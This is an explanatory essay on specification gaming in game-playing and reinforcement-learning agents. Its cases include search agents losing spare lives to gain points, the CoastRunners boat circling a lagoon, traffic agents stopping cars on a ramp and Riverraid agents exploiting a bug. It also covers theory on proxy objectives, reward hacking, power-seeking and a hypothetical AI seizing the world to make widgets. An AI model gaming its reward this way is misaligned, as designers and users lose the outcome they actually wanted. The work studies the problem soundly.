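If the nine dots are worth the usual 10 points each, a spare life brings 90 points on this level. A flawless player never needs a spare life earlier, so each one is worth only those 90 points from the start of the game. If an early level had offered 100 extra points for dying, the flawless player should have taken them. Evidently no early level does, since the perfect score depends on losing no lives there. The player therefore protects every life for 255 levels and then deliberately loses all the spare ones on this level, because both choices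 bring more points.

A search agent with a longer lookahead would still sacrifice lives. It would only be better at recognising when they could no longer raise its score. This is a problem only for someone who wants the agent to finish with lives remaining, and they have left that goal out of the score.

### Positive and negative rewards

The last-life effect depends on a finished game scoring less than continued play. This is true for ordinary game points, which are rarely negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general result about what happens when it isn't true.

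Martin and colleagues study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death, after which the agent observes and does nothing.

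The expected value of a plan is a sum over future steps, where each step contributes its reward multiplied by a discount and by the probability of reaching that step. Steps after death have probability zero, so they add nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that death therefore has the same value as entering a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. This zero follows from how the sum is defined, so nobody has to choose it.

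They then prove two theorems about a version of the agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Certain death is worth 0, and the proofs by Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a different value. If rewards can't be negative, that action must be worth more than 0, so it is better than certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that might let the agent live is worth less than 0, so certain death has the highest value.

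A search agent with a perfect copy of a game nearly meets the condition of a known environment. The assumption about non-zero values is more restrictive. It fails for the character whose coins are 15 seconds away, because every action within his lookahead is worth 0. The theorems also require death to be final, so they apply to the end of the game but don't cover a death followed by a respawn.

If we subtract 10 points from every second in the coin example, collecting coins gives 0 a second and everything else gives −10. On the last life, walking now scores −80 over 13 seconds, and ending the game at once scores 0. The agent therefore jumps into the pit, although it walked before the subtraction. When the character has other lives left, walking scores −80 and dying scores −30. Both scores are 130 lower than before, so dying still scores 50 more than walking. Positive rewards therefore protect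 an agent's last life, but they don't stop it from giving up the others.

A scoring formula that subtracts points for elapsed time can have this effect by accident. Suppose that under Kauten's formula for Super Mario Bros. each clock tick subtracts 1 point, Mario is stuck, and dying ends the run. The agent then scores higher by dying, which subtracts 15 points, than by waiting more than 15 ticks.

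Many programs that learn a reward from demonstrations show the same effect, because they implicitly give the end of an episode a value of 0. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the effect with two small tasks. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or it can end the episode early. Every step gives +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop. A learner biased towards stopping does well on the second task and badly on the first, whatever else it has learned.

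*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that a common learning method with an always-negative reward failed when an episode could end in several ways. The agent tends to end the episode as soon as possible, and only some of the endings may count as success. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning an explicit reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of letting it default to 0. Designers can also use the tendency to end episodes early deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task, where ending the episode generally means a successful landing.

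### Risky rewards and the finality of death

Martin and colleagues' two theorems concern certain death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which death is only a risk. At each step, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or try for a reward of 2 with a one-in-two chance that everything ends. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent turns down the larger reward.

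If the agent respawns after a failure instead of the game ending, it loses only that step's reward. Taking the risk then brings 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 per step, which is the same as the safe policy. The agent will therefore take the risk every time if the risky reward is even slightly above 2, whereas the reward would have to exceed 3 if death ended the game.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether AIXI's missing probability should count as a chance of death. They find it equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. The dispute matters for the theory of AIXI, but much less for console games, where a program can check whether the game is over.

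There is a more general argument that maximising reward favours survival. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2019) prove that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited time tend to avoid a final death under most reward functions. Brief gains do not affect this long-run average. Death leads to one state the agent cannot leave, while staying alive keeps several long-run outcomes possible. For any reward function that favours death, swapping the rewards between states gives another that favours one of those outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man, who avoids an adjacent ghost under most reward functions because staying alive lets him reach other outcomes.

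This offers little protection for spare lives. Losing a life does close off options, since the character can never again be in a state with three lives. But a score that counts only points gives those states the same value as the matching states with two lives, unless the points that follow differ. "Most reward functions" includes many that value the two differently, but a designer who leaves lives out has chosen one that doesn't.

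### When to extend the lookahead and when to change the objective

If the designer wants points and the agent wastes lives that would have earned more of them, a longer lookahead can in principle fix this. The lookahead must extend past the point where the game would end with one life fewer, and the search must play well enough in simulation to score with the extra life. Any discounting must also be weak enough that those later points outweigh the immediate gain from losing the life.

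In many games this is too far to search. The designer can instead add the estimated value of the remaining lives to the score at the cut-off. In the 13-second example, any value above 50 points per life makes the agent walk, and the correct value is 600. This changes the scoring function, but the intended objective is still points, because the estimate stands in for the part of the game the search can't reach. The estimate can be wrong. For example, an agent that still counts 600 points per life just before a time limit will pass up points to save lives it can no longer use.

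If the designer wants the agent to preserve lives for their own sake, for instance because careful play is more pleasant to watch, the objective has to include them. Even with perfect lookahead, the agent will otherwise keep its lives only while they bring points. The scoring function also needs correcting if its rewards make ending the game better than playing on. A longer lookahead would make that problem worse, because it would count more seconds of negative reward against survival.

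## Is there a general rule that optimisers use up what they are not scored on?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested something close to a general rule. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he writes that a system optimising an objective that depends on only k of n variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which can be very bad if people care about one of those variables. If this always happened, a search agent that maximises points would lose all its lives in every game, and the rule would fully explain Mario's jump into the pit.

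Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that Edge.org dates to 14 November 2014. Russell's remark has the same date, but he probably wrote it a little later, because MIRI's blog post about the discussion, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (18 November 2014), mentions it only in an update. Russell's undated slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, repeat the claim for human values: if the objective omits some of them, an optimal policy often sets those to extremes. Both versions include the word "often", and most of the difficulty is in working out when the claim applies.

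An agent has a reason to change a variable left out of its score only if the change improves something that the score counts. The wiki entry *Edge instantiation* discusses a system that maximises the number of smiling faces and therefore makes each face as small as possible. Face size isn't in the objective, but smaller faces presumably leave room or material for more of them. MIRI gives the example of an AI that calculates as many digits of pi as it can, for which the best plan is to turn all available resources into computers. Nearly everything people value also needs resources, so an AI with almost any goal would compete for them. In a video game, the closest equivalent to these resources is probably time, but it's less clear that keeping a life uses up time.

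### A model with a shared limit

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out a mathematical version of this competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model has these parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes. The designer values all of them, so the designer's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the agent reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
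- Each attribute i has a minimum value b<sub>i</sub>.
- The agent gets a scoring function, which they call a proxy, that counts only some of the attributes and rises with each one it counts.
- The agent changes the state gradually, and the proxy approaches the highest value it can have.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, which would free some room under the limit, and use that room to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the world could not have settled.

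For example, suppose an agent can have any mixture of coins and health that adds up to at most 10, with neither below zero. The designer's utility is √coins + √health, but the proxy counts only coins. The agent starts with 1 coin and 9 units of health.

| Coins (the proxy) | Health | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The agent ends at 10 coins and no health, as the theorem requires, but the first swaps of health for coins help the designer. At the start, a small increase in coins is worth three times as much to the designer as an equal increase in health. Once there are 5 of each, the advantage is gone, and every swap after that does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a general version of this. If the proxy counts the attributes that matter most at the margin and the agent wastes nothing, small improvements in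 the proxy also improve utility, so an incomplete score can look perfectly good in early tests.

Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the final state is bad. If the designer's utility were coins + health/10, then 10 coins and no health would be the best outcome, and leaving out health would have done no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the same point about their theorem, which they call unsurprising.

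Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy does real harm, eventually bringing utility below any given level. The main condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if the main condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can push as high as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

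The theorem guarantees unlimited harm only when the omitted attribute can fall far enough. A life counter stops at zero, so the theorem can't show that neglecting three lives is a disaster. Health in the example also stops at zero, and utility never drops below 3.16 once the agent is using the whole budget.

Even in the main illustration in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the loss is limited. The example is a content-recommendation website that gives equal weight to advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each value at 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, those two end up at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. The agent has no reason to push the omitted values below zero, because a negative value also has a positive square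 and uses up the budget. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

### Four games with different exchanges

Lives don't always fit this model. The table shows four invented games in which an agent has to finish with at least one life. Each entry is the highest score the agent can reach if it finishes with the given number of lives.

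| Lives left | Steady exchange | Lumpy exchange | No exchange | Deaths cost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Choice of a points maximiser | 1 life | 1 or 2 lives | any | 3 lives |

The game with the steady exchange behaves as Theorem 1 predicts. The agent can score another 100 points for each life it gives up, so it finishes with the minimum number of lives. The theorem assumes that attributes change smoothly, whereas lives come in whole units, but this makes no difference as long as each life given up raises the score.

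In the lumpy game, giving up one life saves enough time to reach a gem, but giving up another doesn't save enough to reach a second gem. The proof requires every sacrifice, however small, to produce some gain in what the proxy counts, which isn't guaranteed when lives and gems come in whole units. The agent will certainly give up the first life, but its score is the same whether or not it gives up the second, so its tie-breaking rule decides whether it stops with more than the minimum number of lives.

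When the agent can't trade lives for points, each has its own limit and the agent can reach both at once. Giving up a life doesn't make room for a higher score, so the step in the proof that relies on this trade doesn't apply. The agent still neglects lives, but maximising the score doesn't push the number of lives to an extreme.

In the last game, each death sends the character back and wastes time that could have earned points. Ending with more lives therefore goes with having more points, so an agent that optimises only for points keeps all three lives. Lives are usually protected in this way, because they are worth points later on. The model can't represent this, because in it raising one attribute never makes it easier to raise another.

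The same game can be classified differently depending on how far the agent looks ahead. In the earlier example with the coins near the respawn point, dying earned an extra 50 points within 13 seconds but lost 550 over the whole game. An agent that searches only 13 seconds ahead can therefore gain points by giving up lives, even though this lowers its final score. A theorem about what happens to omitted attributes can thus be correct for the search but wrong for the whole game.

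Theorem 1's prediction of the final number of lives can also be correct but uninformative. Many arcade games end only when the player has no lives left, so careful and careless players both finish with zero. Even the perfect Pac-Man player does, after protecting every life for 255 levels. A designer concerned about wasted lives cares when and why the player lost them, which the final count doesn't show.

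Finally, the model assumes that the agent eventually finds every way to trade an unscored resource for a higher score. Playfun, which chose between at most 40 candidate steps at a time, fell far short of this. An agent with a weak search may keep a life because it never finds a way to raise its score by losing one, or lose a life because it never finds the way across a pit. The theorem also does not explain Mario's jump in World 1-3 unless someone first shows that dying raised the score.

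### Aiming for a moderate score

A forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, also questions Russell's remark. It describes an AI that can make 10 widgets in the ordinary way, 15 with more efficient methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or an astronomical number by taking over the world. An AI that maximises widgets would take over the world. If its goal is exactly 15, it seems to have no need for anything extreme and might just make the 15 widgets.

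The post then argues that the problem comes back when the world is uncertain. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. For any plan, the expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

An efficient factory scores −4 if it averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2. If the AI stockpiles parts and takes control of its suppliers, it might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and score −0.01. The widget target is moderate, but the AI has a reason to make the variance unusually low.

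This second step mostly disappears in an emulator, where a fixed sequence of button presses always gives the same result and so has zero variance. An agent whose target is exactly 1,000 points has no further reason to control the game once it finds a sequence that reaches 1,000. But it also has no reason to prefer finishing with three lives over finishing with one. A moderate target can remove the incentive to sacrifice lives for extra points without giving lives any value. If the only sequence the agent has found that hits the target includes a death, it will still play that sequence.

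### When is a score safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues compare how a proxy and the true objective rank an agent's policies (its possible rules for choosing actions), rather than asking where an optimiser ends up. They call the proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy score but lowers the expected true score, and unhackable otherwise.

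By this definition, a proxy is hackable only if it can go up while the true objective goes down. An agent can therefore neglect lives even when the proxy is unhackable. If two routes earn equal points but one loses a life, switching to that route doesn't raise the proxy. A score that gives every policy zero is also unhackable, although it's useless.

Unhackable proxies are very rare when the agent may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective rates every policy the same. This standard rules out any useful simplification of the objective.

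An example with three routes gives the idea. The proxy counts points, and the designer also values each remaining life at 200 points.

| Route | Points | Lives left | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 1 | 400 |

The proxy ranks the routes in the same order as the designer does, but it is hackable if the agent can mix them. Suppose the agent takes C with a probability of 55% and A otherwise. This averages 110 points and a true value of 220, which is more points than B but a lower true value. To rule out every such mixture, differences in true value between routes would have to be strictly proportional to differences in points, and counting lives separately would then change nothing.

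A search agent in a deterministic game usually picks one sequence of button presses from a finite list, rather than a mixture of sequences. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. Points would be such a proxy if no available sequence earned extra points by losing more lives than those points were worth. The three routes above meet this condition. A real game offers so many sequences that at least one probably breaks it, but a designer would have to find that sequence to be sure.

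Being hackable also doesn't mean that optimisation will end badly. In the example, an agent that maximises points takes route C, which is also the designer's first choice. The damaging mixture exists, but a perfect optimiser has no reason to settle on it. Skalse and colleagues' result therefore rules out a very strong guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often agents will waste lives.

### Do more capable agents do worse?

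Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then measured the true reward, which the agents had not trained on. They varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

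They sort the flaws into three types. In misweighting, the proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, like the 1-point deduction for a lost life in Space Invaders. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city might monitor only its highways and push congestion onto local streets. A search that counts points correctly but only for the next 13 seconds has a similar problem, though the fault is in the lookahead and the scoring function may be fine.

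Pan and colleagues don't have a separate type for omitted objectives. They class a COVID proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, but one could also call it misweighting with a weight of zero.

On five of the nine proxies, the agents ended up with a low true reward as they became more capable, and in four of those five the change was sudden. One traffic proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars near a highway on-ramp. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their own cars on the ramp, which let the highway traffic move faster but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

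The insulin experiment is closer to the case of omitted lives. The proxy included the patient's medical risk but left out money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the reduction in risk was expected to save, so their treatment was worse for a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost.

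Three of the four traffic proxies and the COVID proxy that ignored politics also caused trouble, but neither Riverraid proxy did as the networks grew. In one Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the player's plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's own points. This is almost the reverse of Murphy's situation, because the proxy counted survival but not points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points as a side effect.

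That protection was incomplete, because some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. They stayed alive without shooting or making progress. The other Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smoothness, while the true reward was for surviving and moving smoothly. Longer training improved both rewards at first, but then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. So a proxy that looked safe when the experimenters varied the size of the network could look unsafe when they varied the length of training.

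Optimising a proxy can do harm even if the proxy usually rises with the true objective. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs for each agent they examined and found a positive correlation in most cases, including cases where optimisation did harm. In a game, good players tend to have both more points and more lives than bad ones, but this doesn't show that an agent will keep its lives as it gets better at finding points.

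All of these agents had trained controllers, so the results don't transfer directly to search. More computing power could make a search agent either more or less likely to protect its lives. If it looks further ahead, it may find that keeping a life earns points later, and start protecting it. If it instead tries more sequences within the same few seconds of play, it may find a way to gain points by dying that it used to miss. The experiments with trained controllers can't show which effect is larger, and the answer presumably depends on the game.

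### How much does a designer have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the broadest claim about omitted objectives in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. A search agent ranks its simulated futures in the same way. They note that most published examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually repair the objective. They are also unsure whether the scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, are easy to avoid. They intend their own model to show when a very capable agent causes a catastrophe despite a designer's best efforts.

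They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold somewhere between two values. The first, the "contemporary value", is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the agent's surroundings or of what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained controller, for instance, falls over and lies there. The second, the "primordial value", is the best average result when a highly capable agent optimises a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect the primordial value to be far lower, because a capable agent can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

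Their first theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true objective if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ q)

Here T is the threshold, q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. Each possible outcome has a probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

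The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the designer has to list alternatives. The list gets longer as each outcome becomes harder to achieve. If T is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is a lot to write by hand but easy for a computer to store.

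Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers. For an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, they say that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. With the same threshold, a single terabyte would require q to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which the theorem takes as an input.

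The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns about one outcome learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their second theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but an agent still can't generalise from one group to another. They argue that the grouping doesn't help much if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also prove, in a third theorem, that under a mild condition even a proxy with very little information can improve on the contemporary value if the agent optimises it only weakly, which is relevant to the remedies discussed later.

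Super Mario Bros. fits these assumptions poorly. It has no valuable starting position that an ignorant agent would leave intact. An agent that presses no buttons loses a life when the clock runs out, and one that presses them at random is unlikely to survive for long. The value of lives also generalises very well. Once a designer decides that a life is worth 600 points, the program can read the number of lives from one byte of memory and multiply it by 600, so the designer doesn't need to describe millions of separate outcomes.

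## Do other game programs give up things their score omits?

Programs other than playfun also give up things that their score leaves out. A Go program may let a comfortable lead shrink to half a point, and one steering a boat in a racing game may never finish the race. But it isn't always clear that anyone wanted the thing the program gave up. Some agents that die on purpose would stop if they were better at the game, even if the scoring stayed the same.

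### AlphaGo's shrinking leads

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19×19, and at the end each scores a point for every spot they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, so the game can't end in a draw and the narrowest possible win is half a point.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It combined a search through possible moves with neural networks, which learn from examples. Silver (2016) describes how DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then adjusted it through self-play towards "the correct goal of winning games". Another network learned to predict who would win from a given position, but not by how much. The search could use this prediction instead of continuing to the end of the game.

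Suppose one move wins by 20.5 points with a probability of 99.0% and another wins by half a point with a probability of 99.1%. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second, giving up 20 points for a tenth of a percentage point. If both moves have the same chance of winning, it may play either, because it ignores the margin. Go players call a needlessly loose move "slack". A few slack moves can be sensible, because a player who is ahead may give up points to avoid a complicated fight. But once every reasonable move wins, giving up points no longer makes the win safer.

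AlphaGo's slack play made its strength harder to interpret. Andy Okun reports that at the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, China, DeepMind's David Silver measured that strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start. Silver warned that these might not convert directly into human handicaps. Professional players suggested that this might be because AlphaGo tends to play slack moves when ahead, so a version with a three-stone head start might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up. The day before the talk, AlphaGo had let the champion Ke Jie come within half a point.

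AlphaGo also played strangely when it was behind, as in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, which it lost. Anders Kierulf says in *Wishful Thinking* that maximising the chance of winning worked well while that chance was good, but that AlphaGo's play became much worse when the chance dropped. Two of the bad moves were threats that Lee could easily refute. Kierulf says such moves lose points or at least reduce later opportunities.

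AlphaGo's score left out the margin of victory, but that explains only part of this behavior. When only wins count, losing by 50 points is no worse than losing by one, so a program gains little by protecting points in a lost game. But reducing later opportunities also lowers the chance of winning, which AlphaGo's score did count, so the search or the networks must have misjudged the threats.

DeepMind probably never intended AlphaGo to win by a large margin. The rules of Go give nothing extra for one, and Silver describes winning as the correct goal. By that standard, the slack moves in AlphaGo's wins weren't specification gaming. They become a fault when someone wants something else from the program, as when a student asks it for the best move in a position that is already won.

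### KataGo's score term

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a Go program that counts the margin as well as the win. His stated reasons are to make it more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. KataGo's search values a finished game at

±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x<sub>0</sub>) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x is the final margin in points, x<sub>0</sub> is the margin that KataGo expects when it starts the search, and b is the width of the board. The constant c sets how much the margin matters. Wu began the main training run with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The arctangent curve is steep around the expected margin and flattens on both sides, so the second term stays between −c and c.

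With c at 0.4, a full-size board and an expected win by 10.5 points, the formula gives these values:

| Final result | Win or loss | Margin term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 30.5 | +1 | +0.21 | 1.21 |
| Win by 10.5 | +1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Win by 0.5 | +1 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Loss by 9.5 | −1 | −0.21 | −1.21 |

Each percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02 on this scale. Letting the lead shrink from 10.5 points to half a point is therefore as bad as losing 6 percentage points of winning chance. A program that counts only wins would give up the same 10 points for even the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

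However, KataGo can now give up some of its chance of winning for points. Suppose one plan guarantees a win by 10.5 points, while a riskier plan wins by 30.5 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 9.5. The certain win is worth 1.00 and the riskier plan averages about 1.09, so KataGo would choose the riskier plan. This example is simplified, because KataGo estimates the margin term from a predicted average and spread. Someone who only wants to win matches would consider that choice a mistake. The flattening of the curve limits the problem, and Wu chose this shape partly to keep the program from chasing large but unlikely gains.

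Wu also resets x<sub>0</sub> at the start of every search. If it stayed at zero, a program leading by 60 points would be on the flat part of the curve, where a 5-point loss lowers the curve's value only about a tenth as much as it does near the centre. KataGo would then play slack moves again whenever it had a big lead.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each spot on the board, and Wu finds that this speeds up its learning. A win or loss alone reveals little about which part of the board the network misjudged. But predicting the margin doesn't make the program try to increase it unless the search includes that prediction in its value. Similarly, the Mario package reports the remaining lives next to the reward, but reporting them doesn't make them count toward it.

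A post in the forum discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* proposes a smaller change. The program would have one evaluator for winning and another for points. When the two ranked different moves first, it would play the one with the larger margin if that lowered its winning chance only by a tiny amount, such as 0.01%. KataGo's formula gives points much more weight. Near the expected margin, one extra point is worth about 0.67 percentage points of winning chance, nearly 70 times the forum's example.

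The post also suggests that extra points could protect against the program's errors in evaluating the board. A program that misjudges a corner may lose a game it had evaluated as a half-point win, but it would probably still win with a 20-point lead. If so, even a designer who cares only about winning has a reason to include the margin in the score.

### Leela Chess Zero and the 192-move win

A chess game has no margin of victory, but a program can take much longer to win than it needs to. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program whose search follows AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess as well as Go. Leela evaluates positions by the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

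In the forum discussion *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018), Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, reported in 2020 that Leela outplayed the leading program Stockfish in the middle of the game but behaved oddly once it was winning. He said it gave away pieces for nothing and played well only when a draw under the 50-move rule was near. The rule makes a game a draw if both sides make 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

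Brausch posted a game against Stockfish that he considered won for Leela from move 40, but Leela didn't deliver checkmate until move 192. It promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, and on move 143 it moved away the rook that protected its knight, so Stockfish took the knight. That left Leela with a king and a rook against a lone king. A perfect player always wins this ending within 16 moves, but Leela took 49, just under the limit of 50 moves after which a player can claim a draw.

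The evaluations Leela printed during those moves suggest why. Its advantage, measured in pawns, fell from about 70 just after the capture to about 7 on move 183, when the draw was close. By move 186 it had jumped to 128, presumably because the search had found a checkmate. Early on, moving the king aimlessly hardly lowered the chance of winning, so Leela's score barely favoured a quicker win. Similarly, playfun became careful in Bubble Bobble only on its last life. Both programs were wasteful until the waste noticeably affected their scores.

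A short lookahead probably contributed. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a setting that records a forced checkmate as soon as the search finds it. A certain win is worth slightly more than a very likely one, so a search that found the checkmate earlier would have favored it. However, if both were certain, a win in 5 moves and a win in 40 would still have had the same value unless the score included a term for the length of the game.

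The developers were already working on one. Six days before Brausch's game, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how long the game will last. The developers hoped that the search could use it to find shorter wins and do less "shuffling", or aimless moving back and forth. They also wanted to use it to manage the program's thinking time, and in the games from which the network learns, so that the network might pick up better habits. The release alone couldn't change how Leela played, because the developers still had to train networks with the new output.

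As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the resulting term is small and optional, and AlphaZero had nothing like it. Leela's list of settings gives the details. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and the length of the game counts only when the evaluation is beyond 0.80 in either direction. An evaluation of 0.80 corresponds to an expected result of 90%, with a draw counting as half a win. The bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03, or 1.5 percentage points of expected result. The term also favours longer losses. (The list gives the bonus per move as 0.00, presumably a rounded figure, since an exact zero would switch the bonus off.)

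Leela can accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a quicker game, but only when the game is nearly decided. KataGo's margin term has no such threshold, so it also applies in close games.

Whether the intended objective included game length depends on who is using the program. In a tournament, a win in 192 moves earns the same point as a win in 50. But the extra moves waste computing time for someone testing chess programs and are tedious for someone watching. They also give the program more chances to blunder into a draw. The score would already include this risk if the program's estimates were perfect, but they aren't, so a preference for shorter wins may also protect the result.

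### A boat that doesn't finish the race

People playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners normally try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race and trained an agent to maximise them.

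The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

This is a clearer case of an omitted objective than the pit jump in Super Mario Bros., because OpenAI states both what it wanted and what it had assumed about the score. Weak optimisation can't explain the behaviour, since the agent was very good at collecting points. A better optimiser might find a higher-scoring circle, but it would have no reason to finish the race unless finishing brought more points.

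A search agent could end up in the same circle. OpenAI's agent learned by reinforcement learning, so it had to come across the lagoon during training before it could make a habit of circling there. A search agent needs no earlier experience of the lagoon, but it does need to reach the targets in simulation. If the lagoon lay beyond its lookahead, it might drive along the course from one target to the next and finish the race by accident. With a longer lookahead, it would see the targets reappear and stay in the lagoon to keep hitting them, so looking further ahead could make its behaviour worse in this game.

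### Road Runner and Q\*bert

Two agents learned to lose lives as part of a routine that earned points. In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird collects seed and runs away from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to die at a precise moment. The game then made it repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than it could on Level 2. The paper credits the discovery to earlier work by Bellemare and others.

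The agent did in effect die to stay on the easier level, but only because it was bad at the harder one. Saunders and colleagues say that Level 2 takes a long time to master. They call the trick a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's play make it worse, though a very different way of playing would be better. They add that a human gamer would never get stuck there. They also note that the game does give an incentive to avoid dying on Level 1, but that the agents don't become good enough to learn it.

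The agent's training was also a problem, because it was too weak for the agent to learn how many points it could score with a life on Level 2. The agent also discounted later points by a factor of 0.99 per step, so points 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of their full value. Even an agent that knew how to play Level 2 might therefore have preferred the quick points from Level 1. An ideal player could still lose spare lives on purpose, as the best Pac-Man players do, but would presumably do it where it gained the most points per life.

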